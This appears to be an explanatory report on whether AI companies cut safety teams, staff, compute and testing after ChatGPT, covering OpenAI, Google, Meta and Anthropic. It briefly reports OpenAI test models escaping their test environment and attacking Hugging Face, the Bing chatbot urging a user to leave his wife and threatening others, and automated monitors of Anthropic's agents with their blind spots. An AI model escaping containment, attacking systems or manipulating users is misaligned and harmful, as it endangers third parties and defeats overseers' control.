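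Leike's account fits a race to the bottom, since he described products taking priority over research that customers would never see. Internal politics may also have contributed, because Sutskever had just lost a struggle for control of OpenAI, and a team he led might have lost resources even if the company had no rivals.

The researchers who stayed joined other groups, and John Schulman, another co-founder, became head of alignment. He left for Anthropic in August 2024, as Leike had done in May. Schulman wrote that he wanted to focus on alignment and return to technical work. He added that OpenAI's leaders had supported alignment research and that he was not leaving for lack of support. His statement is the best evidence that not every departure was a protest, although departing executives often have reasons to be polite.

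Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, thought the problem went beyond one team. He left in April 2024 after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. That August, he told Fortune (2024) that people focused mainly on AGI safety and preparedness were losing influence. He thought Altman and Brockman had been consolidating power since the boardroom dispute, but said he had no inside knowledge of what went on between them. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

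Within two weeks of Superalignment's end, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee of directors and senior staff to make recommendations on critical safety decisions. The committee reviewed decisions and did not do alignment research, so Fortune (2024) was misleading in presenting it as a new team with Superalignment's task, led by Altman. In September, OpenAI made it an independent committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and Altman was no longer a member.

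The committee lost most of its internal safety experts within a year. OpenAI had appointed five senior employees to sit alongside its directors. By April 2025, only the head of security and the chief scientist still had the same or similar jobs at the company, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism. The other three were Schulman; Aleksander Madry, who led Preparedness; and Lilian Weng, who led Safety Systems and left in November 2024. Weng joined Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, and Schulman later moved there from Anthropic.

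### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment at OpenAI

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world could handle increasingly powerful AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving after more than six years and that the team would close. He wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other frontier developer, nor the world was ready for AGI.

Brundage said he left because he believed he would have more influence outside the company, wanted to be less biased, and felt he had done what he came to do. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024), published in Fortune, reported that he also objected to limits on what he could publish. He favoured cooperation with China on AI safety and warned that a "zero-sum mentality" made companies more likely to cut corners.

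OpenAI said that it fully supported Brundage's decision, was grateful for his work and expected him to have a wider impact as an independent researcher. Its reply did not address his judgement about readiness.

Most of the team's work seems to have continued elsewhere at OpenAI. Quartz reported that the economists moved under the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the rest joined other teams. Some projects went to the new Mission Alignment team, according to Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues*. At least one colleague who had worked closely with Brundage left soon afterwards and gave the closure as one of her reasons. OpenAI kept much of the staff but no longer had a group whose job included telling the company that it was unprepared.

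Steven Adler, another OpenAI safety researcher, left around the same time. In January 2025 he described the race to AGI as a very risky gamble, because a company that wanted to act responsibly could still face rivals who cut corners to catch up. His account was the closest to the economists' idea of a race to the bottom among those of former OpenAI staff who explained their concerns.

Altman had announced the Mission Alignment team on 25 September 2024, the day Murati and two research leaders said they were leaving. Joshua Achiam led the team, which promoted OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 and moved its seven employees to other teams, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed that February. Achiam became "chief futurist", assigned to study how AI would change the world.

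Mission Alignment had little in common with Superalignment besides the word "alignment", though several news outlets treated it as Superalignment's successor. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* did so outright, and Gizmodo did so more tentatively. According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI called Mission Alignment a support function that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission. TechCrunch, in a passage quoted by Ftrain, also described the team's purpose as communicating that mission. OpenAI attributed the team's closure to routine reorganisation and said its members had moved to similar work.

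OpenAI probably lost little technical research when Mission Alignment ended, but it lost a small group whose job was to remind people at the fast-growing company of its purpose. Achiam gave up his new post in July 2026.

### Preparedness and the 2026 merger at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or attack computer systems. In a race to the bottom, this sort of work should suffer early. OpenAI announced the team in October 2023, though Obsolete dated it to that December, when the company published its first Preparedness Framework.

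Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was its first head and held the post for less than a year. In July 2024, OpenAI reassigned him to research on AI reasoning and did not announce the change publicly. The company told CNBC he would still work on core AI safety. The move alarmed a former senior employee, who told Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power.

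His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, moved to product work. In April 2025 he announced that he had become an "intern" on a team developing healthcare applications because he wanted to write code again after years in management. OpenAI said that several teams now shared the preparedness work, including those for evaluations and safeguards. It said a Safety Advisory Group of employees would oversee them, led by Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years. The group's leadership would rotate every year.

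Sharing safety work among teams can make it harder to track, which makes it harder for employees to notice lapses or object to them. One former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so scattered that they could never tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept the promise, or who was responsible.

OpenAI later restored the post of head of preparedness and in February 2026 gave it to Dylan Scandinaro, who came from Anthropic. A larger change followed in July, when Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the company's head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led Safety Systems since 2024, left after the reorganisation, and Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head.

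In a memo obtained by WIRED, Chen linked the demands on safety staff to much faster model training and much shorter release cycles at OpenAI. He wanted safety staff to be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models, products and launches. The memo is good evidence that pressure on the safety teams had grown, but weaker evidence that rivals caused it, since better tools and AI help with research can also speed up development.

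Chen's argument for integration has some merit, because safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model can find problems while they are still easy to fix. A separate team that sees the model only shortly before launch may have to choose between delaying the launch and rushing a fix. OpenAI, Google and Meta have all made some version of this argument.

Critics reply that a safety team inside a research department has less independence and less power to delay or stop a product. A research chief who has promised a model by a certain date has a reason to doubt a colleague who wants another month of tests. Glaese's background in alignment should reduce this danger at OpenAI, but the arrangement then depends heavily on one person. The critics' case is strongest for catastrophic risks, where a safety team may be most useful when it opposes a release.

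In mid-August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Weeks earlier, models that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The newspaper reported OpenAI called the change part of a "streamlining process" before it sold shares to the public. Altman had asked employees to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT.

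OpenAI rejected this account. On 18 August a spokesperson said that Preparedness still existed, with research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Engadget corrected its story and apologised in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), saying it now understood that the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team.

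The Financial Times did not withdraw its report, but the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, pointed out that neither side disputes how responsibility was divided among senior staff in existing teams. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. The two sides disagree mainly about whether specialists still form a team if they share a head of safety but no longer have a head of preparedness.

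Constantin objected that no single team now had a complete view of the risks. That could matter in a case like the attack on Hugging Face, because a model that escapes a test and breaks into another company's systems raises questions about cybersecurity, test design and alignment at once. Jain could consider those questions together, but she also has to manage the rest of OpenAI's safety work.

Brockman defended the restructuring as a response to more capable models, which needed "more robust" safeguards. He said it would connect research, safety, security and model development more closely, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. The same article cited a Financial Times source who described growing anxiety among staff that OpenAI was "not focused enough on the ball". OpenAI was then trying to catch up with Anthropic, whose estimated annual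 revenue was $47 billion, compared with $40 billion for OpenAI.

Other safety leaders left that summer. Agarwal left in July, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August after less than a year. But OpenAI also lost its chief revenue officer and former chief operating officer that month. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributed the departures mainly to a change of strategy, and quoted a source who considered them an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. Because commercial executives left too, it is less likely that OpenAI was singling out safety staff. The departures are consistent with OpenAI reorganising to compete for business customers, which could weaken safety work even if no one intended it.

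### Google's responsible-AI groups

Google had a public fight over AI ethics before ChatGPT. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who together led its Ethical AI team, lost their jobs in December 2020 and February 2021 after disputes, including one over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google then placed its responsible-AI researchers under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering.

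Google split up its safety work when it merged Google Brain and DeepMind in April 2023. DeepMind's alignment researchers became part of Google DeepMind, while the responsible-AI researchers stayed in Google Research under James Manyika. This left the people studying bias and fairness outside the unit that would build Google's most capable models.

Another group, Responsible Innovation, checked new products against Google's AI Principles. WIRED reported in January 2024 that Google had split it up after its founder, Jen Gennai, left her role as leader. Google moved the group's reviewers to Trust and Safety, where they could go on checking products, and presented the change as a way to strengthen the work.

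A month later, Google DeepMind announced a new organisation called AI Safety and Alignment, which combined existing teams with new ones, including one for AGI safety. Its leader was Anca Dragan, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. The organisation covered everyday product failures as well as long-term dangers, and its early priorities included preventing bad medical advice, protecting children and reducing bias.

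In April 2024, Pichai moved the responsible-AI researchers from Google Research to Google DeepMind to bring them closer to the people building models. Other responsibility teams moved to Trust and Safety, where Google said it was investing more in AI testing. The changes were part of a wider reorganisation that Pichai said would help the company move faster.

Bloomberg reported in March 2024 that Google had cut a small number of jobs in its Trust and Safety department while others there worked around the clock on problems with Gemini, Google's main AI model. Even a few cuts during such an emergency suggest that Google's general drive to reduce costs had reached people it urgently needed.

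Google seems to have consolidated its safety teams more than it closed them. It moved much of its safety research into the unit that builds its models and created a new organisation for alignment. Axios wrote in 2024 that reorganisations at Google and Meta had scattered safety staff, but that describes Google's Responsible Innovation team better than the researchers who moved to Google DeepMind.

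### Meta's responsible-AI team and risk reviewers

Meta began breaking up its responsibility teams before ChatGPT came out. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2022 that the company had disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, a group of about two dozen people who looked for possible harms in its products. Meta said most of the team would continue similar work elsewhere. This closure makes it harder to blame the later ones on ChatGPT.

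Meta's Responsible AI team, formed in 2019, studied problems such as whether the company's algorithms treated different groups fairly. In November 2023, The Information reported that Meta had broken up the team and was moving most of its members to the generative AI product group that Zuckerberg had formed that February, and others to an AI infrastructure team.

Meta said it would keep investing in responsible AI and that the staff would continue to support that work across the company. Placing them in the product group could have helped them fix problems earlier, as the company suggested, but it also put them under managers whose main task was to release products. This closure, more directly than the others, made a separate safety team part of a company's response to ChatGPT.

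Meta's safety work also included having human reviewers assess, before release, whether new features on Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp could violate privacy, harm children or spread dangerous content. In May 2025, the American broadcaster NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these risk assessments.

Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually receives an immediate decision from an AI system. The system identifies the risks and lists requirements the team must meet before launch. Teams can still ask for a human review, but it no longer happens by default.

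Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new or complicated issues. The documents showed that it was also considering automating decisions in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. A former Meta executive warned that faster launches with less scrutiny would create greater risks. Who is right depends largely on how well the system recognises unusual cases, because a dangerous feature that it classifies as routine may never reach a human reviewer.

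Meta reorganised its AI work again in June 2025, when it created Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI. In October it cut about 600 jobs from the new division. Wang told staff that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to reach a decision.

In the same week, Meta also told employees in its risk organisation that it was cutting jobs because automated systems could now do more of the reviews. The company said its risk programme had matured and the changes would let it innovate faster while keeping high compliance standards. Unlike the members of the Responsible AI team, some of these employees had no new post. The cuts meant that fewer people could object to a launch, but whether Meta's products became less safe depends on the quality of the automated reviews.

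### Anthropic's growth and the resignations of February 2026

Anthropic's safety teams grew as OpenAI's lost senior people. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, led research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Leike joined in May 2024 to lead a new alignment team. He planned to continue several lines of research from Superalignment, including how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check.

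When Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic, OpenAI lost a leading alignment researcher, but his research continued at a direct competitor. If most departing safety researchers go to rivals, closing a safety team moves safety work between companies more than it reduces the industry's total. Some work may still be lost, because a new team has to recruit staff and restart experiments.

A third group at Anthropic, Safeguards, grew out of the company's trust and safety work. It writes rules for using Claude, trains systems to detect and block misuse, and investigates people who try to get around them. A related research team, led by Mrinank Sharma, studied defences against misuse, including attempts to use AI to make biological weapons.

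Sharma resigned on 9 February 2026 and published his farewell letter on X. He wrote that the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and a series of connected crises. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for him and the organisation to act on their values under constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. He planned to return to Britain and study poetry.

Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for Sharma's work, but that he had not been its head of safety or in charge of its wider safeguards. The correction was fair, because some headlines had exaggerated his position, but it did not address his remark about pressure. In his letter, Sharma did not name any decision he opposed or any rival that had caused the pressure, so the letter supports a general concern about Anthropic's culture more than a specific charge.

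Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in the same week over the company's decision to show advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued in the New York Times that people had confided their private fears and beliefs to the chatbot, and advertising would create an incentive to exploit them. OpenAI said that it would label advertisements clearly and that they would not influence ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig's objection was much more specific than Sharma's and concerned a source of revenue, but *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) presented the departures at the two companies as one story about researchers warning of risks.

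Researchers have also pressed for changes without resigning. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) reports that by October 2026, some at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were publicly criticising their employers' decisions and pushing executives towards stronger safety measures and government oversight. They could do so partly because companies were competing hard to hire them, with offers to the most sought-after researchers reaching hundreds of millions of dollars the previous year.

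That influence partly supports the idea of a race to the top. Such pressure probably protects safety work best when the people who care about safety are famous model builders, since companies will try very hard to keep them. Meta's risk reviewers had no comparable bargaining power.

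## Did the people, money and computing power given to safety rise or fall?

OpenAI almost certainly has more people working on safety than it did when ChatGPT came out, but they probably make up a smaller share of its staff. Anthropic almost certainly spends more on computing power for safety than it did in 2023. The evidence for both companies is thin because the best-known headcount is a columnist's rough estimate and Anthropic's figure for computing power covers a single week.

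### Counting safety staff

In her Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Parmy Olson (2026) compared investment in AI safety jobs to a "rounding error" beside the money spent on making AI more powerful. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees.

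Olson called the count a rough estimate. Mentat objected that it did not define "safety", although alignment research, red-teaming, trust and safety, and policy are different jobs. Staffing also varied widely between companies, which the average does not show. OpenAI had about 200 safety staff and xAI reportedly had two or three, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. The count did not include Meta.

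The total number of employees is uncertain too. OpenAI had about 4,500 in March 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), and Anthropic had roughly 5,000 in June, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026). That would leave 1,500 of Olson's 11,000 for Google DeepMind and xAI, which seems too few. Anthropic may have been much smaller in March, when Olson published her column. If it wasn't, the true share is probably below 3.4%. With 15,000 employees, for example, the same 373 people would make up 2.5%.

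A survey of the AI safety field in 2025 gave much lower figures. For technical safety research, it listed 15 full-time equivalents at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind, 40 at Anthropic and 5 at Meta. Two people working half-time on safety count as one full-time equivalent. The survey's author looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then made what he called an intuitive guess.

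Several readers thought these figures were too low. One believed Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Another noticed that the author's estimates for past years kept rising as he found more researchers, and suggested the current total might need to be 50% to 100% higher. The author agreed he might have underestimated Google DeepMind and Anthropic, partly because many employees work on safety only part of the time.

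But even if the survey missed half of OpenAI's researchers, its corrected figure would be 30, far below the 200 in Olson's count. Most of the gap probably comes from different definitions of safety work. The survey included only teams working full-time on technical safety or on interpretability, while Olson's count presumably includes people who test products or deal with misuse.

The survey is also a poor guide to how the companies' teams have grown. It put the whole field at about 1,100 people in 2025, up from about 400 in an earlier count for 2022. The number of technical researchers doubled from 300 to 600 over that period, but many of the new ones worked outside the companies. The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, accounted for 50, and the independent evaluator METR for 31. The survey's growth curve uses each organisation's present size for every year of its existence. The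 curve therefore shows OpenAI with 15 safety researchers in both 2016 and 2025, and all the growth it shows comes from new organisations.

OpenAI had about 375 employees in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, so 200 safety staff would have been more than half the company. Unless safety really did occupy that many employees then, the number of people working on it has risen.

Safety staff probably fell as a share of OpenAI's employees. The 200 safety staff made up about 4.4% of the company's 4,500 employees in March 2026. In early 2023, the same share would have been 17 people, and OpenAI probably had more than that because it already had alignment researchers and a trust and safety division. OpenAI planned to reach 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, according to Intelligibberish. At that size, it would need about 155 more safety staff to stay at 4.4%.

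Temporary transfers can change these counts quickly. Anthropic reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to security work in 2026. That would be about 3% of its staff, and almost as many people as Olson's count implies for Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. Whether the move increases safety effort depends on how long the engineers stay and whether security counts as safety work. Protecting a powerful model from theft prevents harm to the public, but it also protects the company's most valuable property.

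### Why the share and the level can move apart

Consider an invented company that grows from 300 employees to 4,000. Safety staff make up 10% of the company at first and 4% later.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All employees | 300 | 4,000 |
| Safety staff | 30 | 160 |
| Safety share of all employees | 10% | 4% |
| Researchers, including safety staff | 200 | 800 |
| Safety share of researchers | 15% | 20% |
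| Major releases a year | 2 | 20 |
| Safety staff per release | 15 | 8 |

The share of the company's staff working on safety has fallen by more than half, even though its safety staff has grown more than fivefold and a larger fraction of its researchers now work on safety. This is possible because most of the new employees are not researchers. A critic and the company could therefore both cite accurate figures to support opposing views.

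The number of safety researchers is a better measure of how much safety research gets done than their share of a company's staff. Discovering a method for detecting deception in a model takes roughly the same effort at a company of 300 people as at one of 4,000. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) defines success in a similar way, since its first goal is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". For that goal, 160 researchers are better than 30, whatever the rest of the company is doing.

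Testing and monitoring are different because the work grows with the number of models and users. The most informative measure would be safety staff per release or per million users, which could fall even as the number and share of safety staff rose. In the example, each major release has about half as many safety staff available as before, although the company employs many more of them.

The share of resources a company gives to safety is a better measure of its priorities than the total amount, and it is also what most of the economic models predict. Those models describe a tradeoff between safety and speed and leave out work such as sales, so the best test would compare the number of safety staff with the number of researchers and engineers who make AI systems more capable. Olson compared safety staff with all employees, which can make a company look less careful just because it hired more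 salespeople.

### What the companies are hiring for

Job advertisements suggest that sales offices account for much of the recent growth. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), a study for the research institute Epoch AI, compared openings at several frontier developers in early March 2026 with those from a year earlier.

Sales and related jobs, the largest category at both companies, rose from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Jobs helping customers put AI to use, which often require technical skills, grew especially fast, from 5% to 11% of openings at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. Research made up only 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

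In the study, OpenAI had 21 openings related to designing its own chips. These made up 3% of its list, so the list had about 700 openings. Applying the study's percentages to that total gives roughly 200 openings in sales and 50 in research.

Denain and Hutcheson did not count safety openings separately. Some safety jobs would fall under research, while others, such as building systems that detect misuse, could fall under engineering. They cautioned that job advertisements describe the jobs a company wants to fill, not its current staff. One listing for a research engineer could lead to ten hires or none. Companies compete directly for famous researchers, so public listings may understate research hiring more than sales hiring.

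Another count, *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, put sales at about 40% of openings at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but only 6% at Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind needs few salespeople because Google distributes its models through Search, Android and other products. Epoch's figures for sales were lower, at around 30%, but the two counts may have used different dates or defined sales jobs differently. Small changes in either study's percentages would therefore mean little, but both show OpenAI and Anthropic recruiting heavily for sales.

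This hiring probably lowers safety's share of all employees without taking anyone away from safety work. It could even increase the safety level if revenue from the new customers pays for more researchers. But customers also create work for safety staff, who watch for misuse and investigate complaints. If a company adds customers much faster than it adds people to do that work, safety per customer falls, as safety per release does in the example.

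### OpenAI's 20% promise

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The promise was therefore for a fixed amount, although many people understood it as a permanent one-fifth share.

The distinction matters because OpenAI's spending on computing power has been growing about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI's Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If its computing power grew equally fast and the team received one-fifth of the 2023 capacity at once, that amount would have been less than 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise in full while safety's share of its computing power fell by about nine-tenths.

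OpenAI does not appear to have kept even its promise of computing power for the Superalignment team, since Fortune's sources said in 2024 that the team never received it. After OpenAI dissolved the team, other safety researchers may have used some of what it would have received, but no team remained whose leaders could publicly demand that the company keep its promise.

OpenAI's broken promise of computing power for safety research is better evidence about its priorities than the headcounts are, because the company chose the amount itself and the complaints came from its own researchers. But the broken promise does not prove that safety research received less computing power than before ChatGPT, since OpenAI could have delivered a smaller increase than it promised.

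### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic has since published an estimate that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research and development driven by AI itself took about 12%. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026, Anthropic proposed that companies report how much of their research AI carries out, how well they oversee AI agents and how they divide their computing power.

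That week may not be typical, since safety's share would look smaller while Anthropic was training a large new model and larger between training runs. The total also leaves out the computing power used to answer customers' questions. Without comparable figures for earlier years, the 6% does not show whether the share has risen or fallen, though it is close to the 5% that Gan assumed in his model of racing AI labs.

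Anthropic cautioned that the share does not measure its overall safety effort, because safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported this caveat along with the figures. The caveat is reasonable, since a researcher can spend months studying one finished model, while training the next may occupy thousands of chips continuously.

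But researchers may also use little computing power because they cannot get more, as reportedly happened with Superalignment. To tell which explanation applies to Anthropic, outsiders would need to know how much computing power its safety researchers requested and how much they received.

The amount of computing power used for safety has almost certainly risen, whether or not its share of the total has. According to figures supplied for this report, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That rate is close to $40 billion a year, about 90 times the 2023 figure. Even if half of the 2023 spending had gone to safety, Anthropic could match that amount with a little over 0.5% of its current spending.

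Some of this computing power now does work that people might once have done. In August 2026, an automated system checked more than a billion decisions by Anthropic's AI agents before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, IT之家 reported. Another system reviewed agents' completed actions and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people examined only the 50 or so with the highest priority.

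Headcounts reflect almost none of this kind of safety work. No team of human reviewers could check a billion decisions in a month, so automation has let Anthropic do something new as well as save labour. But people see only about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts, so the automated system determines what is serious. If it repeatedly makes the same mistake, even extensive monitoring could provide little protection.

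Anthropic also wrote that it would expect its measurements to shift if companies coordinated to slow frontier development, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged. This implies that competition affects at least some of its current choices. Anthropic has an interest in making that argument because it wants common rules, but the statement is still notable because the company presents itself as especially careful.

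### Could outsiders check the figures?

Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor measurements like these. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal by Dean and Larsen (2026), describes how auditors could check how several companies divide their computing power. Each company would keep a database of everything it ran on its chips, recording the chip-hours, type of work, model and data. It would classify each job as capabilities work or something else and publish the totals.

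The proposal is meant to verify a slowdown in AI development. In its example, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%. Dean and Larsen concede that a company could cheat their basic method by mislabeling its work, and would have a strong reason to do so if it wanted to keep racing. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with additional checks.

That would be accurate enough to detect a drop from 66% to 20%. It might not be accurate enough to track safety, which made up only 6% of Anthropic's research computing. A drop from 6% to 4% would cut the computing power for safety by a third, but could easily be smaller than the margin of error. Less capabilities research would not necessarily mean more safety research either, since in the example of a slowdown, 51% of the computing power goes to serving customers.

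### Money

Anthropic has ample cash for safety work. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Hiring 1,000 more safety researchers at an assumed cost of $1 million each per year would use less than 1% of the cash on hand annually. The number of qualified people, the supply of chips and managers' choices are more likely to limit the safety budget.

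Anthropic's planned spending on computing is far larger. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) reported in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that the filing revealed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz put the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, which presumably includes contracts other than leases. These commitments put pressure on Anthropic to keep selling, because it will owe much of the money even if a safety problem delays a model.

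According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation and must legally balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty allows directors to spend money on safety work that brings in no profit, but does not require them to spend any particular amount.

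Mowshowitz thought the filing played down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so that the company would sound normal. He may be right, since investors are a different audience from the researchers and policymakers Anthropic usually addresses about safety. Any company that published a safety budget would have the same incentive to suit its audience. It could describe reliability work as safety to regulators and as product development to shareholders, and both descriptions could be accurate.

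## Did the companies test less and release sooner?

AI companies have probably shortened testing for most models, but they have become more cautious with the few they consider most dangerous. Google and Microsoft rushed out chatbots in early 2023 despite objections from their own staff, and by 2025 OpenAI was giving some safety testers only days to examine a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. In 2026, however, Anthropic withheld its most capable model from general release and OpenAI delayed its own, because both were so good at breaking into computer systems.

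None of the four companies publishes a consistent record of how long it tests each model. The usable evidence comes from employees, outside testers and the companies' own documents, and it has many gaps. Machine-compiled wikis contain precise tables of "weeks of evaluation before and after ChatGPT", but their figures have no traceable source, so they can't be used as evidence.

### Bing and Bard

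In January 2023, Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty* warned that whatever restraint Google and Meta had shown could erode as they tried to prove they had not fallen behind. Altman called it disappointing that Google planned to "recalibrate" its concern for safety. He promised that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models grew more powerful, according to *Are we racing toward AI catastrophe?* (2023).

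In long conversations within days of its launch in February 2023, the Bing chatbot told Roose, the New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, and it threatened other users. Microsoft then limited each conversation to five questions. Long conversations are an obvious thing to test, so Microsoft either tested too few of them or decided to release the chatbot before fixing the faults.

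Microsoft's staff had warned of other problems well before the launch. Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of a New York Times report, drew on internal documents and accounts from 15 current and former employees of the two companies. Around May 2022, ethicists and others at Microsoft wrote that the technology behind the planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Some thought a search engine was a particularly bad place for a system that sometimes made things up. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, replied that experts from across the company had worked on Bing and that linking the chatbot to search results had made it more accurate.

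Microsoft was already moving quickly before ChatGPT came out. In the summer of 2022 Nadella decided that the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it, and that autumn the company began breaking up one of its largest ethics teams. But competition clearly added to the hurry. In March 2023 Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, told colleagues that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term "just because they got started first". He called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. Choi and colleagues' model predicts rushed releases when companies believe, as Schillace did, that the first to release wins in the long term.

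Google's decision on Bard is the best-documented case of a company overruling its reviewers. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, relied on internal documents and 18 current and former workers. Google scores products in several categories before release. In December 2022, Jen Gennai, who led the Responsible Innovation group, told her team that some compromises might be necessary. Products still had to score 100% on child safety, but 80% or 85% might be enough on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. Google also set up a fast-track review called the "Green Lane" and planned to let product teams do some reviews themselves.

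Employees who tried Bard before its launch found serious faults. One called it "a pathological liar", and another reported that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would have led to a crash. In February, an employee wrote an internal message asking Google not to release Bard, which nearly 7,000 people viewed. In March, two reviewers on Gennai's team recommended blocking the launch. People familiar with the process told the New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks.

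Gennai gave a different account. She said that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions, added more risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. She also said that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether it should go ahead. The accounts conflict over whether she made the risks look smaller. But even by her account, reviewers could describe dangers but not object to the release, so the review had very little power.

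In 2020, Google had considered Meena, an earlier chatbot, too risky to release. Meena and Bard make a good comparison because the same company was judging the same kind of technology before and after ChatGPT. The comparison is imperfect because Google had almost three more years to improve its models and at first released Bard only to some users. Google could therefore have released Bard without lowering its standards, but Gennai's remarks about fairness scores suggest that it lowered at least one of them.

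The earlier standards had gaps too. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of Google's products were almost entirely voluntary, except in parts of its cloud business and in sensitive areas such as biometrics and children's products. Some colleagues believed that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

Both companies kept releasing features with flaws they already knew about. In mid-2024, Google reportedly cut back the AI summaries in its search results after a public backlash. Microsoft delayed the broad release of Recall, a feature that regularly takes pictures of a user's screen, over privacy and security concerns. Axios' *Big tech companies trip in race to take AI mainstream* (2024) attributed these setbacks to known flaws. If that is right, longer testing would have helped little, because the problem was how the companies decided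 to act on the results.

### From six months to a few days at OpenAI

OpenAI's record before ChatGPT was uneven. It spent six months testing GPT-4, but its staff had about two weeks to get ChatGPT ready. Helen Toner, then a board member, later said the board learned of the launch from Twitter.

A more serious allegation concerns a model, presumably GPT-4, that OpenAI was preparing in late 2022. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, the journalist Ronan Farrow wrote that Altman told the board a safety panel had approved the model's features, but that when Toner asked for the documents, she found the panel had not approved the most controversial features. If the allegation is accurate, OpenAI's reviews had problems before the race began, and the six months it spent testing GPT-4 make the earlier period look more careful than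 it was.

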